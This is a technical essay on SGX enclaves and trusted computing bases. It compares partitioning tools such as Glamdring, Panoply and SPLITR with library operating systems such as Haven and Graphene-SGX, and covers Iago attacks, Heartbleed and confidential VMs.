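# Do library operating systems defeat the small trusted computing base of enclaves?

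## Enclaves, trusted code and library operating systems

An enclave is a region of a program's memory that the processor blocks all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing. It is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area that the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators cannot read or alter. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. Intel released the best-known version of enclaves in 2015 as Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a set of additional processor instructions. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes their aim as keeping a computation private and intact on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious.

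The typical user of an enclave rents a server in a cloud. In *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven*, Baumann, Peinado and Hunt listed who and what such a customer ordinarily has to trust: the provider's hypervisor, firmware and management software, its administrators, anyone with physical access to the machines (such as cleaners and security guards), and the police of any country where a copy of the data may be stored. An enclave should reduce that list to the processor and the code inside the enclave.

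### What the processor does

Each time software accesses enclave memory, the processor checks that the access comes from code running inside that enclave and that the page belongs at that address. The processor encrypts enclave data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, so the data is readable only within the processor package. Outside code can enter the enclave only at fixed entry points. When an interrupt stops the enclave, the processor stores the enclave's registers in protected memory and gives the operating system dummy values. Enclave code, however, can freely read and write the ordinary memory around it.

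The host operating system still allocates processor time and memory, so it can starve or stop an enclave. Each page fault also reveals to the host which memory page the enclave touched, and timing and cache behaviour leak more information. Most systems papers in this field treat such side channels as out of scope.

The hardware has changed since those papers appeared. According to Gramine's *Introduction to SGX*, the documentation of a widely used open-source project, Intel dropped SGX from its client processors around 2022 and moved it to server chips in a form with weaker physical guarantees. An attacker who inserts hardware between the processor and memory can now replay old memory contents, an attack that the first version detected. In exchange, protected memory can be almost any size. Early chips had 128 MB of it, of which programs could use about 94 MB, so the performance figures from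 the 2010s reflect a memory limit that has largely gone.

### What attestation proves

Remote attestation gives a distant customer evidence that the enclave exists and holds the right program. While the enclave loads, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of its initial code and data. The enclave then requests a report that contains this measurement and a value of its own, usually a public key it has just generated. A special enclave supplied with SGX turns the report into a signed statement whose certificate chain ends at Intel. The customer compares the measurement with the expected one and, if they match, encrypts a secret to the enclave's public key and sends it. In Baumann and colleagues' design, that secret is the key to an encrypted disk holding the application and its data, so the application cannot start until the customer has approved the enclave.

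A match proves that a genuine processor loaded exactly this code, but it is no evidence that the code is good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a "(correctly constructed)" program does what it is told. Nearly all of the dispute over library operating systems is about whether the program is correctly constructed. A program with a known vulnerability still has a valid measurement, so the customer has to know which measurements to refuse, and that gets harder as the measured software grows.

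### The trusted computing base, and one bug

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure can break the security guarantee. "Trusted" means that the user depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust. An enclave's TCB consists of the processor, the Intel components that sign attestations, and all the code inside the enclave, which researchers usually count in thousands of lines (kLoC). Keeping the TCB small is among the oldest principles of computer security, and *A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck, Oswald et al., 2019) presents TEEs as a way to shrink it drastically, because they remove the whole operating system from it. Intel's designers expected developers to put small, security-critical pieces of a program into enclaves.

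Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, shows why the size of the enclave's own code should matter. OpenSSL is the library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The protocol lets a client send a short "heartbeat" message, state its length, and get the same message back. Vulnerable versions did not compare the stated length with the real one, so a client could send a few bytes, declare a length of tens of thousands, and receive its own bytes followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory. OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014) attributes the leak, of up to 64 kilobytes, to this missing bounds check. As *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) explains, the same memory also held the server's private keys, session keys and users' passwords.

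In *SGXBOUNDS*, Kuvaiskii, Oleksenko and colleagues ran the Apache web server with a vulnerable OpenSSL inside an SGX enclave and reproduced the attack. The hardware worked as designed. The processor decrypted the enclave memory because enclave code was reading it, and the server then copied the bytes into a reply. Attestation would not have detected the problem, because the measured program was the one the customer had chosen. Any client that could reach the server could carry out the attack, with no other access to the cloud.

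SGX blocks some exploits. In a standard suite of buffer-overflow attacks, 46 succeeded on an ordinary machine and 16 in the enclave, because the rest relied on an instruction that SGX forbids. But SGX does not isolate the parts of an enclave from one another, so an attacker can reach the keys through a flaw in an image parser or a logging routine as easily as through a flaw in the cryptography.

### Why ordinary programs do not run in an enclave

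To open a file, send a packet, obtain memory or read the clock, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. Enclave code cannot make system calls itself, so the thread has to copy the arguments into ordinary memory, leave the enclave, let outside code make the call, and bring the result back in. Tsai, Porter and Vij note in *Graphene-SGX* that this restriction is partly deliberate, because it gives code in the enclave a chance to inspect each result before the application uses it.

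Other, more mundane obstacles are that ordinary programs load libraries while running, start child processes, and use a few instructions that SGX disallows. Tsai and colleagues also found that components irrelevant to an application's main purpose depend on obscure details of how Linux manages memory and threads. Anyone moving the program into an enclave must either reproduce those details or replace a lot of code unrelated to security.

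Then there is the matter of who answers the calls. Programmers write software on the assumption that the kernel replies honestly, and in the enclave setting the kernel may belong to the attacker. Checkoway and Shacham, in *Iago Attacks*, showed in 2013 what follows. In an Iago attack, a malicious operating system returns false results that mislead a protected program. (Iago ruins Othello merely by talking to him.)

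Suppose a program asks the kernel for new memory and then reads some input into it. A malicious kernel can return an address on the program's stack, which records, among other things, the instruction to go back to when the current function ends. The program then overwrites that record with the input, so the kernel never has to touch protected memory itself. Since the kernel also supplies the input, the attacker now decides where execution continues and can chain together fragments of the program's existing code to perform any computation.

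Checkoway and Shacham used about 600 lines of kernel code to take over a four-line program that only requested 100 bytes. They worked on ordinary Linux before SGX chips existed, and they were careful not to claim that they had broken any particular protection system. Not every old program is vulnerable to such attacks. Cui, Zhao and Lie, who built a tool to search for these weaknesses, observe that a program is vulnerable only if it uses the returned values unsafely.

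An enclave can defend itself with a shield, a layer of code inside it that checks what the host returns and encrypts what leaves. Many checks are simple, such as confirming that a read returned no more bytes than the program requested, or that a reported error is on the short list allowed for that call. To block the stack trick above, the shield that Baumann and colleagues built chooses memory addresses itself instead of accepting them from the host. Van Bulck and colleagues add lower-level requirements. On every entry, the shield must switch to a private stack and clear leftover processor state before it examines pointers and lengths.

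Some false answers look valid, though. Apache's encryption module mixed the process ID and the time into its random numbers, so a kernel that repeated both could replay a recorded connection. A shield could not reject a reused process ID as invalid. The more kinds of calls cross the enclave boundary, the more such cases designers have to anticipate.

### Three ways to fill an enclave

The first is partitioning, in which the developer splits the application and puts only the security-sensitive part in the enclave. A web server can keep its cryptographic keys inside and handle requests outside. Intel and Microsoft publish development kits for this, in which the programmer declares which functions may cross the boundary and a tool generates the connecting code. The developer still has to decide where to split the application, although Glamdring, a research tool, works out much of this from the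 developer's annotations. The trusted code can be very small, but the boundary is new and specific to each application. *TeeRex* (2020) examined publicly available enclaves and found that mistakes in this interface were often the root cause of memory corruption.

A second approach puts the whole application inside the enclave, above a thin layer that forwards calls to the host. *SCONE*, by Arnautov, Trach and colleagues, does this for containers, the packages in which many Linux services ship. Forwarding every call to the C library (the standard routines that nearly all programs use) would have kept the layer tiny but exposed a very wide interface to a hostile host. SCONE instead places the C library in the enclave and forwards the system calls beneath it, encrypting files and network traffic. Its threat model excludes ordinary programming errors in the application, and such exclusions are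 common in this literature. Heartbleed is one of the errors it excludes, and Kuvaiskii and colleagues reproduced it in an enclave running on SCONE. Several people worked on both projects.

The third way adds a library operating system (library OS), a library that provides operating system functions and runs inside the enclave with the application. It handles many system calls itself and passes only a few primitive requests to the host. Haven did this for Windows programs and Graphene-SGX for Linux ones. Graphene-SGX continues today as Gramine. Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues report in *Rapid Deployment of Confidential Cloud Applications with Gramine* that it implements about 170 of Linux's roughly 360 system calls on top of fewer than 50 primitive operations. The user supplies the unmodified program and a signed list of the files it may load, with their hashes. Moving a whole existing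 application into a TEE without rewriting it is called lift-and-shift. Germany's electronic prescription system runs on Gramine, and so do toolkits that put the machine-learning frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow into enclaves.

The line between a thin layer and a library OS is not sharp, and Kowalczyk and colleagues count SCONE among the library operating systems. Moving more code into the enclave enlarges the TCB, but Tsai and colleagues point out that it can also make the interface to the host smaller and simpler, which leaves less room for Iago attacks. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that a library OS may be large and complex and contain bugs, but they argue that the customer controls it and can test it beforehand, which nobody can do with a hostile host. Arnautov and colleagues keep the TCB small because any vulnerability in it may give an attacker the application's data.

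### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

AI workloads now mostly use confidential VMs rather than enclaves. A confidential VM is a TEE around a whole virtual machine, including its guest kernel; Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) judge confidential VMs better suited to lift-and-shift than SGX but note that their TCB is broader. Large models also need GPUs, whose memory an SGX enclave cannot protect. NVIDIA's H100 and later Blackwell chips can extend the protected area to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, traffic between it and the CPU is encrypted, and the customer checks separate attestations for the virtual machine and the GPU. Cloud companies rent out such machines, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) says the field has moved from architecture to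 practical measurement.

The performance overhead of confidential computing has become low. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% when serving language models on a well-configured system, and 30 to 40% with unadjusted software. They work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only the slowdown, assuming that the protection works. A confidential VM takes lift-and-shift one step further by running a full kernel in place of the enclave's library OS, so the old argument about enclaves now applies to much more trusted code.

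### The question

An enclave removes the host from the TCB and can leave a TCB small enough to examine. A library OS keeps the first benefit but gives up much of the second. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on where attacks come from. If the main danger is the cloud operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's systems, a large enclave still shuts them out. But if the added code has enough reachable flaws, an attacker can ignore the host and come in through the application's own network port, as with Heartbleed. The processor decrypts enclave memory for the code running inside, so a flaw in that code can expose the secrets.

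## The case for putting only sensitive code in the enclave

Most of a program's code doesn't need access to its secrets. A web server parses headers, writes logs and keeps track of connections, but only a small part of its code uses the private key. If the whole server runs in one enclave, all of that code can read the key. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system should have only the access its job requires, so the logging code belongs outside the enclave.

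*Glamdring* (Lind, Priebe and colleagues, 2017) argues that an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw anywhere in the enclave, and cites studies in which the number of bugs grows in proportion to the amount of code. Code that never handles a secret therefore adds risk and gets little from the enclave's protection. *PANOPLY* (Shinde, Le Tien and colleagues, 2017) adds that small enclaves could one day be formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet their specification. The systems that researchers had verified by 2017 were orders of magnitude smaller than a library OS.

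How small an enclave can get depends on the program. Lind and colleagues point to VC3, a system for analysing large data sets, whose enclaves make only two kinds of call to the outside, one to read encrypted records and one to write them. That boundary is easy to defend, but few programs have one so simple. For ordinary software, the developer has to divide code that was not designed to be split.

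### How Glamdring splits Memcached

Glamdring is a tool that splits the source code of a C program into two parts, one to run inside the enclave and one to run outside it. Lind and colleagues tried it on Memcached, a server that keeps frequently requested data in memory. They wanted to stop whoever runs the machine from reading or altering the stored data. Clients send Memcached commands such as "set", with a key and a value to store, or "get", with a key to look up.

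The client encrypts and signs each command with a key that it shares with the enclave. The developer marks where secrets enter and leave the program, which takes two annotations for Memcached. One marks the text of the command where the server begins to process it, and the other marks the buffer that holds the reply. If the developer instead marked the point where the server reads from the network, Glamdring would treat all network data as secret.

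Next, Glamdring builds a graph of the program in which every statement is a node. An edge joins two statements if the second uses a value that the first computed, or if the first determines whether the second runs. The dataflow analysis starts from the incoming command and follows the edges forward, collecting every statement that might handle the secret or something derived from it. The set includes the function that breaks a command into words and the one that stores the new value.

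Glamdring must protect data from corruption as well as disclosure, because code that never sees a value may still be able to corrupt it. Glamdring therefore also works backward from the reply to collect every statement that could influence the reply, a technique called backward slicing. Encryption and signatures keep both searches from spreading through the whole program. The tool need not follow the reply after the enclave encrypts it, and it need not trace the command back to the network, because the client's signature would expose any tampering.

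Glamdring puts a whole function in the enclave if any of its statements is in either set. A compiler then writes the two versions of the program and generates the calls between them. An *ecall* enters the enclave, and an *ocall* leaves it to run something outside. Both are slow, so the tool also counts how often a typical workload crosses the boundary and moves a few harmless functions into the enclave where that reduces crossings. In Memcached, moving one function cut the exits from 18 to 2 for each "get" and from 34 to 2 for each "set".

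The last step deals with a weakness in the analysis. Glamdring analyses the program as written, but an attacker who controls the machine can change everything outside the enclave. Lind and colleagues give the example of a debugging flag that the source code sets to zero. If the flag were one, the program would copy secret data out unencrypted. The analysis rules this out and leaves the flag outside the enclave, where an attacker can set it to one. Glamdring therefore has the enclave check such assumptions at run time, in this case that the flag is still zero. The enclave makes similar checks on pointers, and the client numbers its encrypted data so that the host cannot replay an old command.

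### What ended up inside

Lind and colleagues also split LibreSSL, a descendant of OpenSSL, to protect a certificate authority's signing key. They split Digital Bitbox, a bitcoin wallet, as well.

| Application | Total lines | Lines in the enclave | Ecalls | Ocalls | Speed relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached | 31,100 | 12,474 (40%) | 41 | 146 | about 0.3 |
| LibreSSL | 176,600 | 38,291 (22%) | 171 | 613 | 0.6 |
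| Digital Bitbox | 23,300 | 8,743 (38%) | 114 | 51 | 0.7–0.8 |

The percentages leave out some of the trusted code. Memcached's enclave also holds about 5,700 lines of generated code and checks and about 24,700 lines of Intel's development kit, bringing the total to 42,800, more than half of it Intel's. By the same team's count, running all of Memcached takes much more code, with 149,298 lines for SCONE and 746,716 for Graphene, the library OS behind Graphene-SGX.

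Splitting the application is not the fastest approach. The split Memcached handled 160,000 requests a second, compared with 530,000 to 600,000 for the original. Graphene handled 65,000 to 95,000, but SCONE reached 270,000 to 330,000 (without encrypting network traffic) because it avoids leaving the enclave. In LibreSSL, a single arithmetic function central to RSA caused 95% of the enclave crossings, and signing fell from 63 to 36 certificates a second on each core. These measurements come from first-generation SGX chips, so the absolute speeds are out of date.

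The 40% figure for Memcached also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the total includes libevent, a networking library that stays mostly outside the enclave. Of Memcached's own functions, 87% went inside. This is partly because no analysis can determine exactly where every pointer in a C program may point, so a safe tool has to include any function that might touch a secret. The larger reason is that Memcached mostly stores and retrieves secret values. Partitioning can remove little from such a program, and the same may be true of a neural network server, since nearly all of its arithmetic uses the weights.

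LibreSSL suits the method better. Signing certificates needs only the random number generator, the RSA arithmetic and the code that handles certificates, so Glamdring left the modules for secure network connections outside the enclave. Heartbleed was a flaw in that kind of code, and a similar flaw in the split program would leak memory from outside the enclave, where the signing key never appears. It could still leak passwords or session keys, because the developer had marked only the signing key as secret.

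### Delegating to the host

Glamdring reduces the application's share of the trusted code, while Panoply, by Shinde and colleagues, reduces the operating system's share. It delegates services such as files, threads and processes to the host and checks the results, instead of emulating them in the enclave as a library OS does. Unlike SCONE, it leaves even the C library outside the enclave.

To design the checks, Shinde and colleagues went through 309 system calls. They found that 205 return only zero or an error code, which the enclave can compare with a short list. The other 104 return a whole number, which often has an obvious limit. Fifty of the calls also fill in data structures, and for a few of these the developer must specify the acceptable values.

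Delegation means a wide host interface, with 254 functions. Tsai and colleagues count a narrow interface among the advantages of a library OS, but Shinde and colleagues reply that a hostile operating system can carry out the same attacks through a narrow one. A narrow interface may allow the same kinds of attack, but a wide one still needs many more checks. Panoply's own classification gives some reason for concern, since only 91 of the 254 functions are guaranteed either to behave as the standard requires or to abort. The rest include timers, signals and the 66 functions from the C library.

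Panoply adds about 20 kLoC to each application, nearly half of it generated automatically. Shinde and colleagues moved four programs into enclaves and changed 905 lines per program on average. The average hides a wide range:

- the H2O web server needed 154 changed lines
- OpenSSL needed 307
- FreeTDS, a database client, needed 473
- Tor, the anonymity network, needed 2,685.

The Panoply paper describes the 20,000 lines that Panoply adds as two orders of magnitude smaller than Graphene-SGX, which it puts at 1.3 million lines, though Tsai and colleagues later counted the two systems differently. With the applications and their libraries included, the enclaves held between 276,000 and 456,000 lines, because Panoply lets developers choose what to put inside, and in these tests they put in a lot of code.

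The reported 24% of extra processor time needs similar care because its baseline is the time taken to create and destroy empty enclaves, which used most of the processor time in these short tests. The protected H2O server delivered about 70% as many 200-byte pages per second as an ordinary one, and about 26% as many 6-kilobyte pages. Panoply was 5–10% slower than Graphene-SGX on OpenSSL. Shinde and colleagues say they put a small TCB ahead of speed.

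### Attacks on calls between enclaves

Panoply can also split one program across several enclaves, which SGX isolates from one another. Shinde and colleagues put the H2O server's RSA key operations in one enclave and the rest of the server in another. An attacker who exploited a flaw like Heartbleed in the second enclave could not read the key in the first. This applies least privilege within the protected part of the program, which a single large enclave cannot do without some further mechanism.

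But the enclaves have to call each other through the host's operating system. FreeTDS, a database client, shows what can go wrong. It authenticates a remote database by checking its certificate. Shinde and colleagues put the client in one enclave and a certificate manager, the only component with access to the root certificate, in another. The client registers a function to check the certificate, sets some security options, and later calls the manager to verify the certificate.

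The operating system cannot read either enclave, but it knows the standard OpenSSL calls and what they mean. It has at least three ways to make FreeTDS accept a bad certificate:

- It can drop the call that registers the checking function. Nothing reports an error, and the check never runs.
- It can forge a call that makes the manager renegotiate the connection with weak settings, or replay such a call from an earlier session.
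- When the manager answers that a certificate is invalid, it can discard the answer and replay a "valid" from a previous run.

These attacks work even if FreeTDS has no bugs. The original program made these calls within a single process, where nobody could intercept them, so its programmers had no reason to defend them. Encrypting the messages is not enough, because an attacker can drop or repeat a message without reading it.

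Panoply treats calls between enclaves as messages sent over a hostile network. Each enclave first uses attestation to confirm that the other is running the expected code, and it accepts calls only from a fixed list of partners. It encrypts and authenticates every message. To detect replayed messages, the calling enclave picks a random 128-bit number at the start of a session, and both sides increase it with each exchange. The receiver acknowledges each completed call with the current number, and the caller aborts if the acknowledgement is missing or wrong. The operating system can still halt the program, but it cannot change which calls happen or what they return.

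Deciding which code is sensitive is harder in Tor, where a handful of directory servers vote on which of the network's relays are trustworthy. Earlier researchers had used SGX to protect these servers' signing keys and left the rest of the software outside. Shinde and colleagues point out that a malicious operating system can then tamper with the voting without touching the keys, by withholding votes or replaying old messages. They put each server's entire logic in an enclave instead. They aimed to ensure that an attacker who controlled the operating systems of eight of the nine servers could stop the vote but could not get a blacklisted relay accepted. A developer who protected only the code that touches the keys would have left out code that also needs protection. Glamdring's backward slicing is designed to find such code, provided that someone has marked the result of the vote as sensitive,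 as well as the key.

Panoply's threat model assumes that the code in the enclaves has no bugs. This is somewhat at odds with the case for a small TCB, which is that less code tends to have fewer bugs. Panoply defends enclaves against a malicious host, but not against flaws in their own code.

### Partitioning a Java program

C programs are collections of functions, so it is natural to split them between functions. Java programmers organise code into classes, which bundle data with the operations on it. *Montsalvat* (Yuhala, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2023) lets the developer label whole classes as trusted or untrusted. In its example, the bank account class is trusted and the class for the account's owner is untrusted. Classes without a label, such as lists and text strings, can exist both inside and outside the enclave.

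The labels replace the dataflow analysis. Yuhala and colleagues assume that the data in a labelled class is private, as good Java style recommends, so that other code can reach it only through the class's methods. Labelling is much simpler than tracing pointers, but it relies on the developer to notice when one of those methods passes a secret to untrusted code.

An untrusted object cannot hold a direct reference to an object in the enclave, so Montsalvat gives it a proxy, which has the same methods as the real object but no data. When the program calls a method on the proxy, the proxy enters the enclave, finds the real object by its ID number and runs the method there. Java frees an object's memory automatically once nothing refers to it, but each side has its own memory, so a helper thread regularly checks which proxies have been freed and releases their counterparts.

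Yuhala and colleagues tested this on PalDB, a data store from LinkedIn, and GraphChi, which analyses large graphs. The split programs ran 6.6 and 2.2 times as fast as the same programs running whole under SCONE on a Java virtual machine (JVM), the software that normally executes Java. Most of that gain came from Montsalvat compiling the programs in advance and running them without the JVM, which alone made them 2.6 and 1.7 times as fast with all of their code in the enclave. The split accounts for the rest, and its benefit depended on which code stayed inside. Splitting PalDB made it 2.5 times as fast when the reading code was inside and the writing code outside. The reverse arrangement made it only 4% faster, because writing to a file from inside the enclave means leaving it repeatedly.

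In tests with very short methods, calls through a proxy took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as ordinary calls. Partitioning a program can make it faster than running it whole in the enclave if the code left outside does a lot of input and output, but slower if the two parts call each other constantly.

### Automatic partitioning in 2025 and 2026

The usual objection to partitioning is the work it takes. Glamdring needed only two annotations for Memcached, but it also required changing the clients to encrypt their commands. Recent tools have reduced this work, and some also address the concern that an automatic split may be wrong.

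*Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier tools, including Glamdring, for offering no formal guarantee. Its tool, SPLITR, works on LLVM code, an intermediate form into which compilers translate C, C++, Rust and other languages. The developer marks where a secret enters the program, and a companion program works out which other instructions handle it. Doing this for all of OpenSSL, about 426,000 instructions, took under ten minutes and required at most one manual annotation for each level of secrecy.

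SPLITR then treats the split as an optimisation problem, assigning each instruction to the enclave or the host. The developer chooses whether to minimise the code inside the enclave, the number of crossings between enclave and host, both together, or the amount of data that crosses. For a small program that checks one-time passwords, the smallest possible enclave has 635 instructions and requires 53 crossings, while an enclave of 733 instructions requires only one.

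Only a tiny share of code handles secrets directly. Nuzzo and colleagues found 137 such instructions among LibreSSL's 276,000, or about 0.05%. For OpenSSL they give 0.03% in one place and 0.16% in another. These figures are not comparable with Glamdring's 22% for LibreSSL, because they count single instructions rather than whole functions, cover secrecy but not tampering, and exclude the other code that an enclave always has to contain. They still suggest that much of the code Glamdring puts in the enclave is there because of how the program is written.

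Speed varied widely. Memcached ran at close to its native speed. This was far better than Glamdring's result, although the workload was different and the hardware newer. OpenSSL took between 0.88 and 1.74 times as long as the original, depending on what the developer chose to minimise. LibreSSL took about 12 times as long, because it stores large integers in nested data structures that are hard to copy across the enclave boundary. One machine-learning program took 120 times as long under some settings because it writes log messages, which an SGX enclave cannot do by itself.

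Nuzzo and colleagues prove that a correctly labelled program does not leak its secrets to an attacker who can see all memory outside the enclave. The proof assumes that a pointer to public data can never be used to access private data. Enforcing that rule would have stopped Heartbleed from returning private keys. SPLITR does not yet enforce it, so the guarantee applies to the mathematical model but not fully to the programs SPLITR produces.

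Other groups use language models to split the code. *AUTOTEE* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to find sensitive functions, rewrite them and move them into a TEE. In a test on 385 functions, its F1 score (which penalises both missed functions and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) was 0.94 for Java and 0.87 for Python. The rewriting succeeded for 91.8% of the Java functions and 84.3% of the Python ones. *Automated Code Annotation with LLMs for Establishing TEE Boundaries* (Gadey, Gotz and colleagues) uses language models only for the first step, marking the code, especially cryptographic code, that should go inside the TEE.

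These scores are high, but a language model's errors differ from those of static analysis. When Glamdring cannot determine whether a function is sensitive, it puts the function in the enclave, which enlarges the TCB. A language model that overlooks a sensitive function leaves it outside, where the host can read any data it handles. This second error is much worse for this purpose, but an F1 score does not distinguish between the two. It would make sense to let a model propose the annotations and leave the placement to a conservative analysis.

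Language models may be more immediately useful for checking existing boundaries. *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses three common mistakes: sending secrets out of the enclave unencrypted, failing to check inputs, and working directly on memory that the host can change at any moment. Typically, code outside the enclave checks the length of a message and code inside trusts that check, so an attacker who controls the outside code can skip it. Researchers had already used *DITING* (2025), the static analyser this work builds on, to find hundreds of such flaws in open-source projects. Ma and colleagues blame a lack of guidelines for where and how to divide a program, and a lack of test suites that would reveal a bad division.

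Their tool combines fixed repair templates with a language model that fills in the details, such as which variable holds a buffer's length. It repaired 87.6% of 89 flawed cases. They sent five repairs to the maintainers of real projects, who had accepted two by the time of publication. SymTEE, which is on the programme of the software engineering conference FORGE (2026), detects flaws by using a language model to build small test environments around the code at the boundary. It found 24 of 26 missing input checks with no false alarms, at about five cents per analysis. Eleven of the 26 came from real software, and the researchers constructed the others.

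## The case for running whole applications unmodified

Tools such as Glamdring need a program's source code and someone who understands it well enough to mark which data is secret. Many organisations have neither for the software they depend on. Microsoft sells its database, SQL Server, as a compiled program, so a customer who wants it in an enclave has to run it whole. People who favour running whole applications start from cases like this. They care first about whether the program runs and the cloud provider is shut out, and then about how many lines of code the customer has to trust.

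### The standard of one's own data centre

Haven, built at Microsoft Research in 2014, was the first system to protect unmodified programs in this way on an ordinary operating system and processor design. Baumann and colleagues wanted customers to be able to move an application from a private data centre to a public cloud and trust it as much as before, and they state outright that "our goal is not to minimise the TCB". They wanted the application to be about as safe as on the customer's own machine in a locked cage at a colocation facility, where the building's owner supplies only power, cooling and a network connection.

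By that standard, the important thing about trusted code is who chooses it. In an ordinary cloud, the provider chooses the hypervisor and can replace it at any time. With Haven, the customer chooses everything in the enclave and can scan it for malware, inspect it and update it at will. Baumann and colleagues say this addresses the threats of a provider's employee with administrator rights or hardware access and of a government subpoena. A large enclave can work as well as a small one against either threat.

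Haven's library OS comes from Drawbridge, an earlier Microsoft project that reorganised Windows 8 into libraries built on a few dozen basic operations. Drawbridge protects the host from the program, and Haven also protects the program from the host. When SQL Server calls a Windows function, the call goes to a library in the same enclave. The library calls the host only for something the enclave can't supply, such as more memory or a block from the disk, and both the request and the reply pass through Haven's shield.

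### Why Haven never lets the host choose addresses

The shield lets the host control only how much physical memory and processor time the customer gets. Code in the enclave controls everything else, including which addresses the program uses and which of its threads runs next.

For example, when an application requests memory, the shield picks a free address from its own record of which parts of the enclave are in use, then asks the host to supply pages there. The revised version of SGX requires the enclave to accept each new page before using it, and the shield uses this step to confirm that the page is at the right address with the right permissions. The host can therefore refuse to supply a page, but it can't put it somewhere else.

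The shield doesn't let the host choose addresses, because Baumann and colleagues were worried about undiscovered bugs as well as the attack that Checkoway and Shacham demonstrated. To stop that attack alone, the shield could let the host pick an address and reject any that overlapped the stack. But a hostile host might still return a free, valid address that passes this check but is abnormally high, and a program that had never received such an address might mishandle it.

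Haven's enclave always begins at address zero because buggy programs sometimes follow a null pointer, which leads to that address. If address zero lay outside the enclave, the host could place its own data there for the program to read.

The shield treats threads and files in the same spirit:

- Programs use locks to keep two threads from changing the same data at once. If the host managed the locks, it could let both threads in, so the shield manages them itself.
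- Encrypting each file separately would still reveal information through names, sizes and other metadata. Haven instead keeps a private file system inside one encrypted disk image, and the host handles only encrypted blocks.

If the host breaks the rules, the shield shuts the program down. This is acceptable because the threat model already assumes the host can deny service.

Some gaps remained. The host could stop the enclave and restart it with an older copy of the disk, which would still pass every check. The prototype also took the time of day from the host. And SGX as first specified was a poor fit for whole applications, so Haven needed changes to the hardware. For example, ordinary programs routinely handle page faults (attempts to use memory that isn't available yet), but the original specification gave an enclave no trustworthy report of them. Intel changed this and two other things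 in a revised specification.

### Following one file read in Graphene-SGX

Graphene, the Linux counterpart that became Gramine, began in 2011 as a research prototype at Stony Brook University, according to *Announcing Gramine production ready release!* from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the Linux Foundation industry group that hosts the project. The SGX version followed in 2017.

Before running a program, the user prepares a manifest, a configuration file that lists what the program may use. A signing tool adds a SHA-256 hash for each read-only file, such as a library or settings file. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The user can also list untrusted files that the program may access, such as an output file. The program can't open anything the manifest doesn't list.

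The tool signs the finished manifest, and the processor includes it in the enclave's measurement. Attestation therefore covers a particular program and its libraries. Haven's measurement covers only Haven and is the same for every application, so its customers rely on the encrypted disk to determine what runs.

Suppose a web server now reads one of its settings files. Tsai and colleagues describe what happens:

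1. The server calls the C library to open the file. On ordinary Linux, the C library would pass the request to the kernel. Here it calls a function in the library OS, within the same enclave.
2. The library OS finds the file in the manifest, along with its hash.
3. The layer beneath the library OS asks the host to place the file in ordinary memory outside the enclave, and specifies exactly where in the file to start and how much to supply. Only one answer to this request is correct.
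4. Graphene-SGX copies the contents into the enclave before checking them. A check on the outside copy would be worthless, since the host could change that copy a moment later.
5. It divides the contents into chunks of 64 kilobytes, computes an authentication code for each, and arranges the codes in a Merkle tree. It also hashes the whole file and compares the result with the manifest. If they differ, the file does not open.
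6. When the server reads part of the file, Graphene-SGX copies the relevant chunk in from outside again, checks it against the tree, and gives the server the bytes.

In a Merkle tree, each entry above the bottom row is computed from the entries below it, so the top value depends on every chunk of the file. Graphene-SGX builds one to save enclave memory, which was very scarce in 2017. After the first check, it can discard the file, keep only the tree, and verify any single chunk without hashing the whole file again.

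The checks are slow. Opening a 4-megabyte file for the first time took 21 milliseconds, while Linux took less than a microsecond because it doesn't need to read a file to open it. Opening the file again took about nine times as long as on Linux. A 4-kilobyte read took 17 microseconds, compared with about 0.1 on Linux. Most of that time was spent on verification, since reads of unauthenticated files took less than twice as long as on Linux.

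The manifest protects the contents of files but not their metadata. In 2017 the host could still misreport a file's size or a directory's contents, and Tsai and colleagues left that problem for future work. Gramine's current documentation describes a broader defence, in which Gramine keeps its own "shadow" record of the system's state and checks the host's replies against it.

A hash fixed in advance also cannot verify a file once the program changes it. Gramine offers encrypted files for this case, and its *v1.9* release notes, from June 2025, describe a new format that supports recovery.

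### Why thin layers grow

Tsai and colleagues were responding to a widespread belief that a library OS would ruin performance and bloat the TCB, so developers would have to rewrite their applications for SGX. The SCONE and Panoply papers had both argued along these lines.

Proponents of library OSes reply that researchers typically demonstrated thin layers with simple programs, such as a network service with an encryption library, which need very little from the operating system. Even a modestly complex program needs much more. R, a language for statistics, uses dozens of different system calls to run a simple analysis, including the ones that start new processes. The developer can change the program so that it needs less, pass more calls to the host and check the answers, or supply the missing functions inside the enclave. Changing the program takes work each time, and passing more calls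 out gives a hostile host more to exploit. Anyone who wants to support many programs without changing them will therefore keep adding functions to the enclave, and the thin layer comes to resemble a library OS.

The system call *fork*, which copies a running process, shows what reproducing Linux behaviour faithfully can involve. An ordinary kernel does this quickly because the two copies share memory until one of them changes it. Enclaves can't share protected memory, so Graphene-SGX has to start a second enclave with the same manifest. The two enclaves agree on a key and exchange processor-generated reports of what each is running. Once each has authenticated the other, the parent sends the child a snapshot of its memory over an encrypted connection. This took 0.8 seconds for a process using 16 MB and 2.7 seconds for one using 128 MB.

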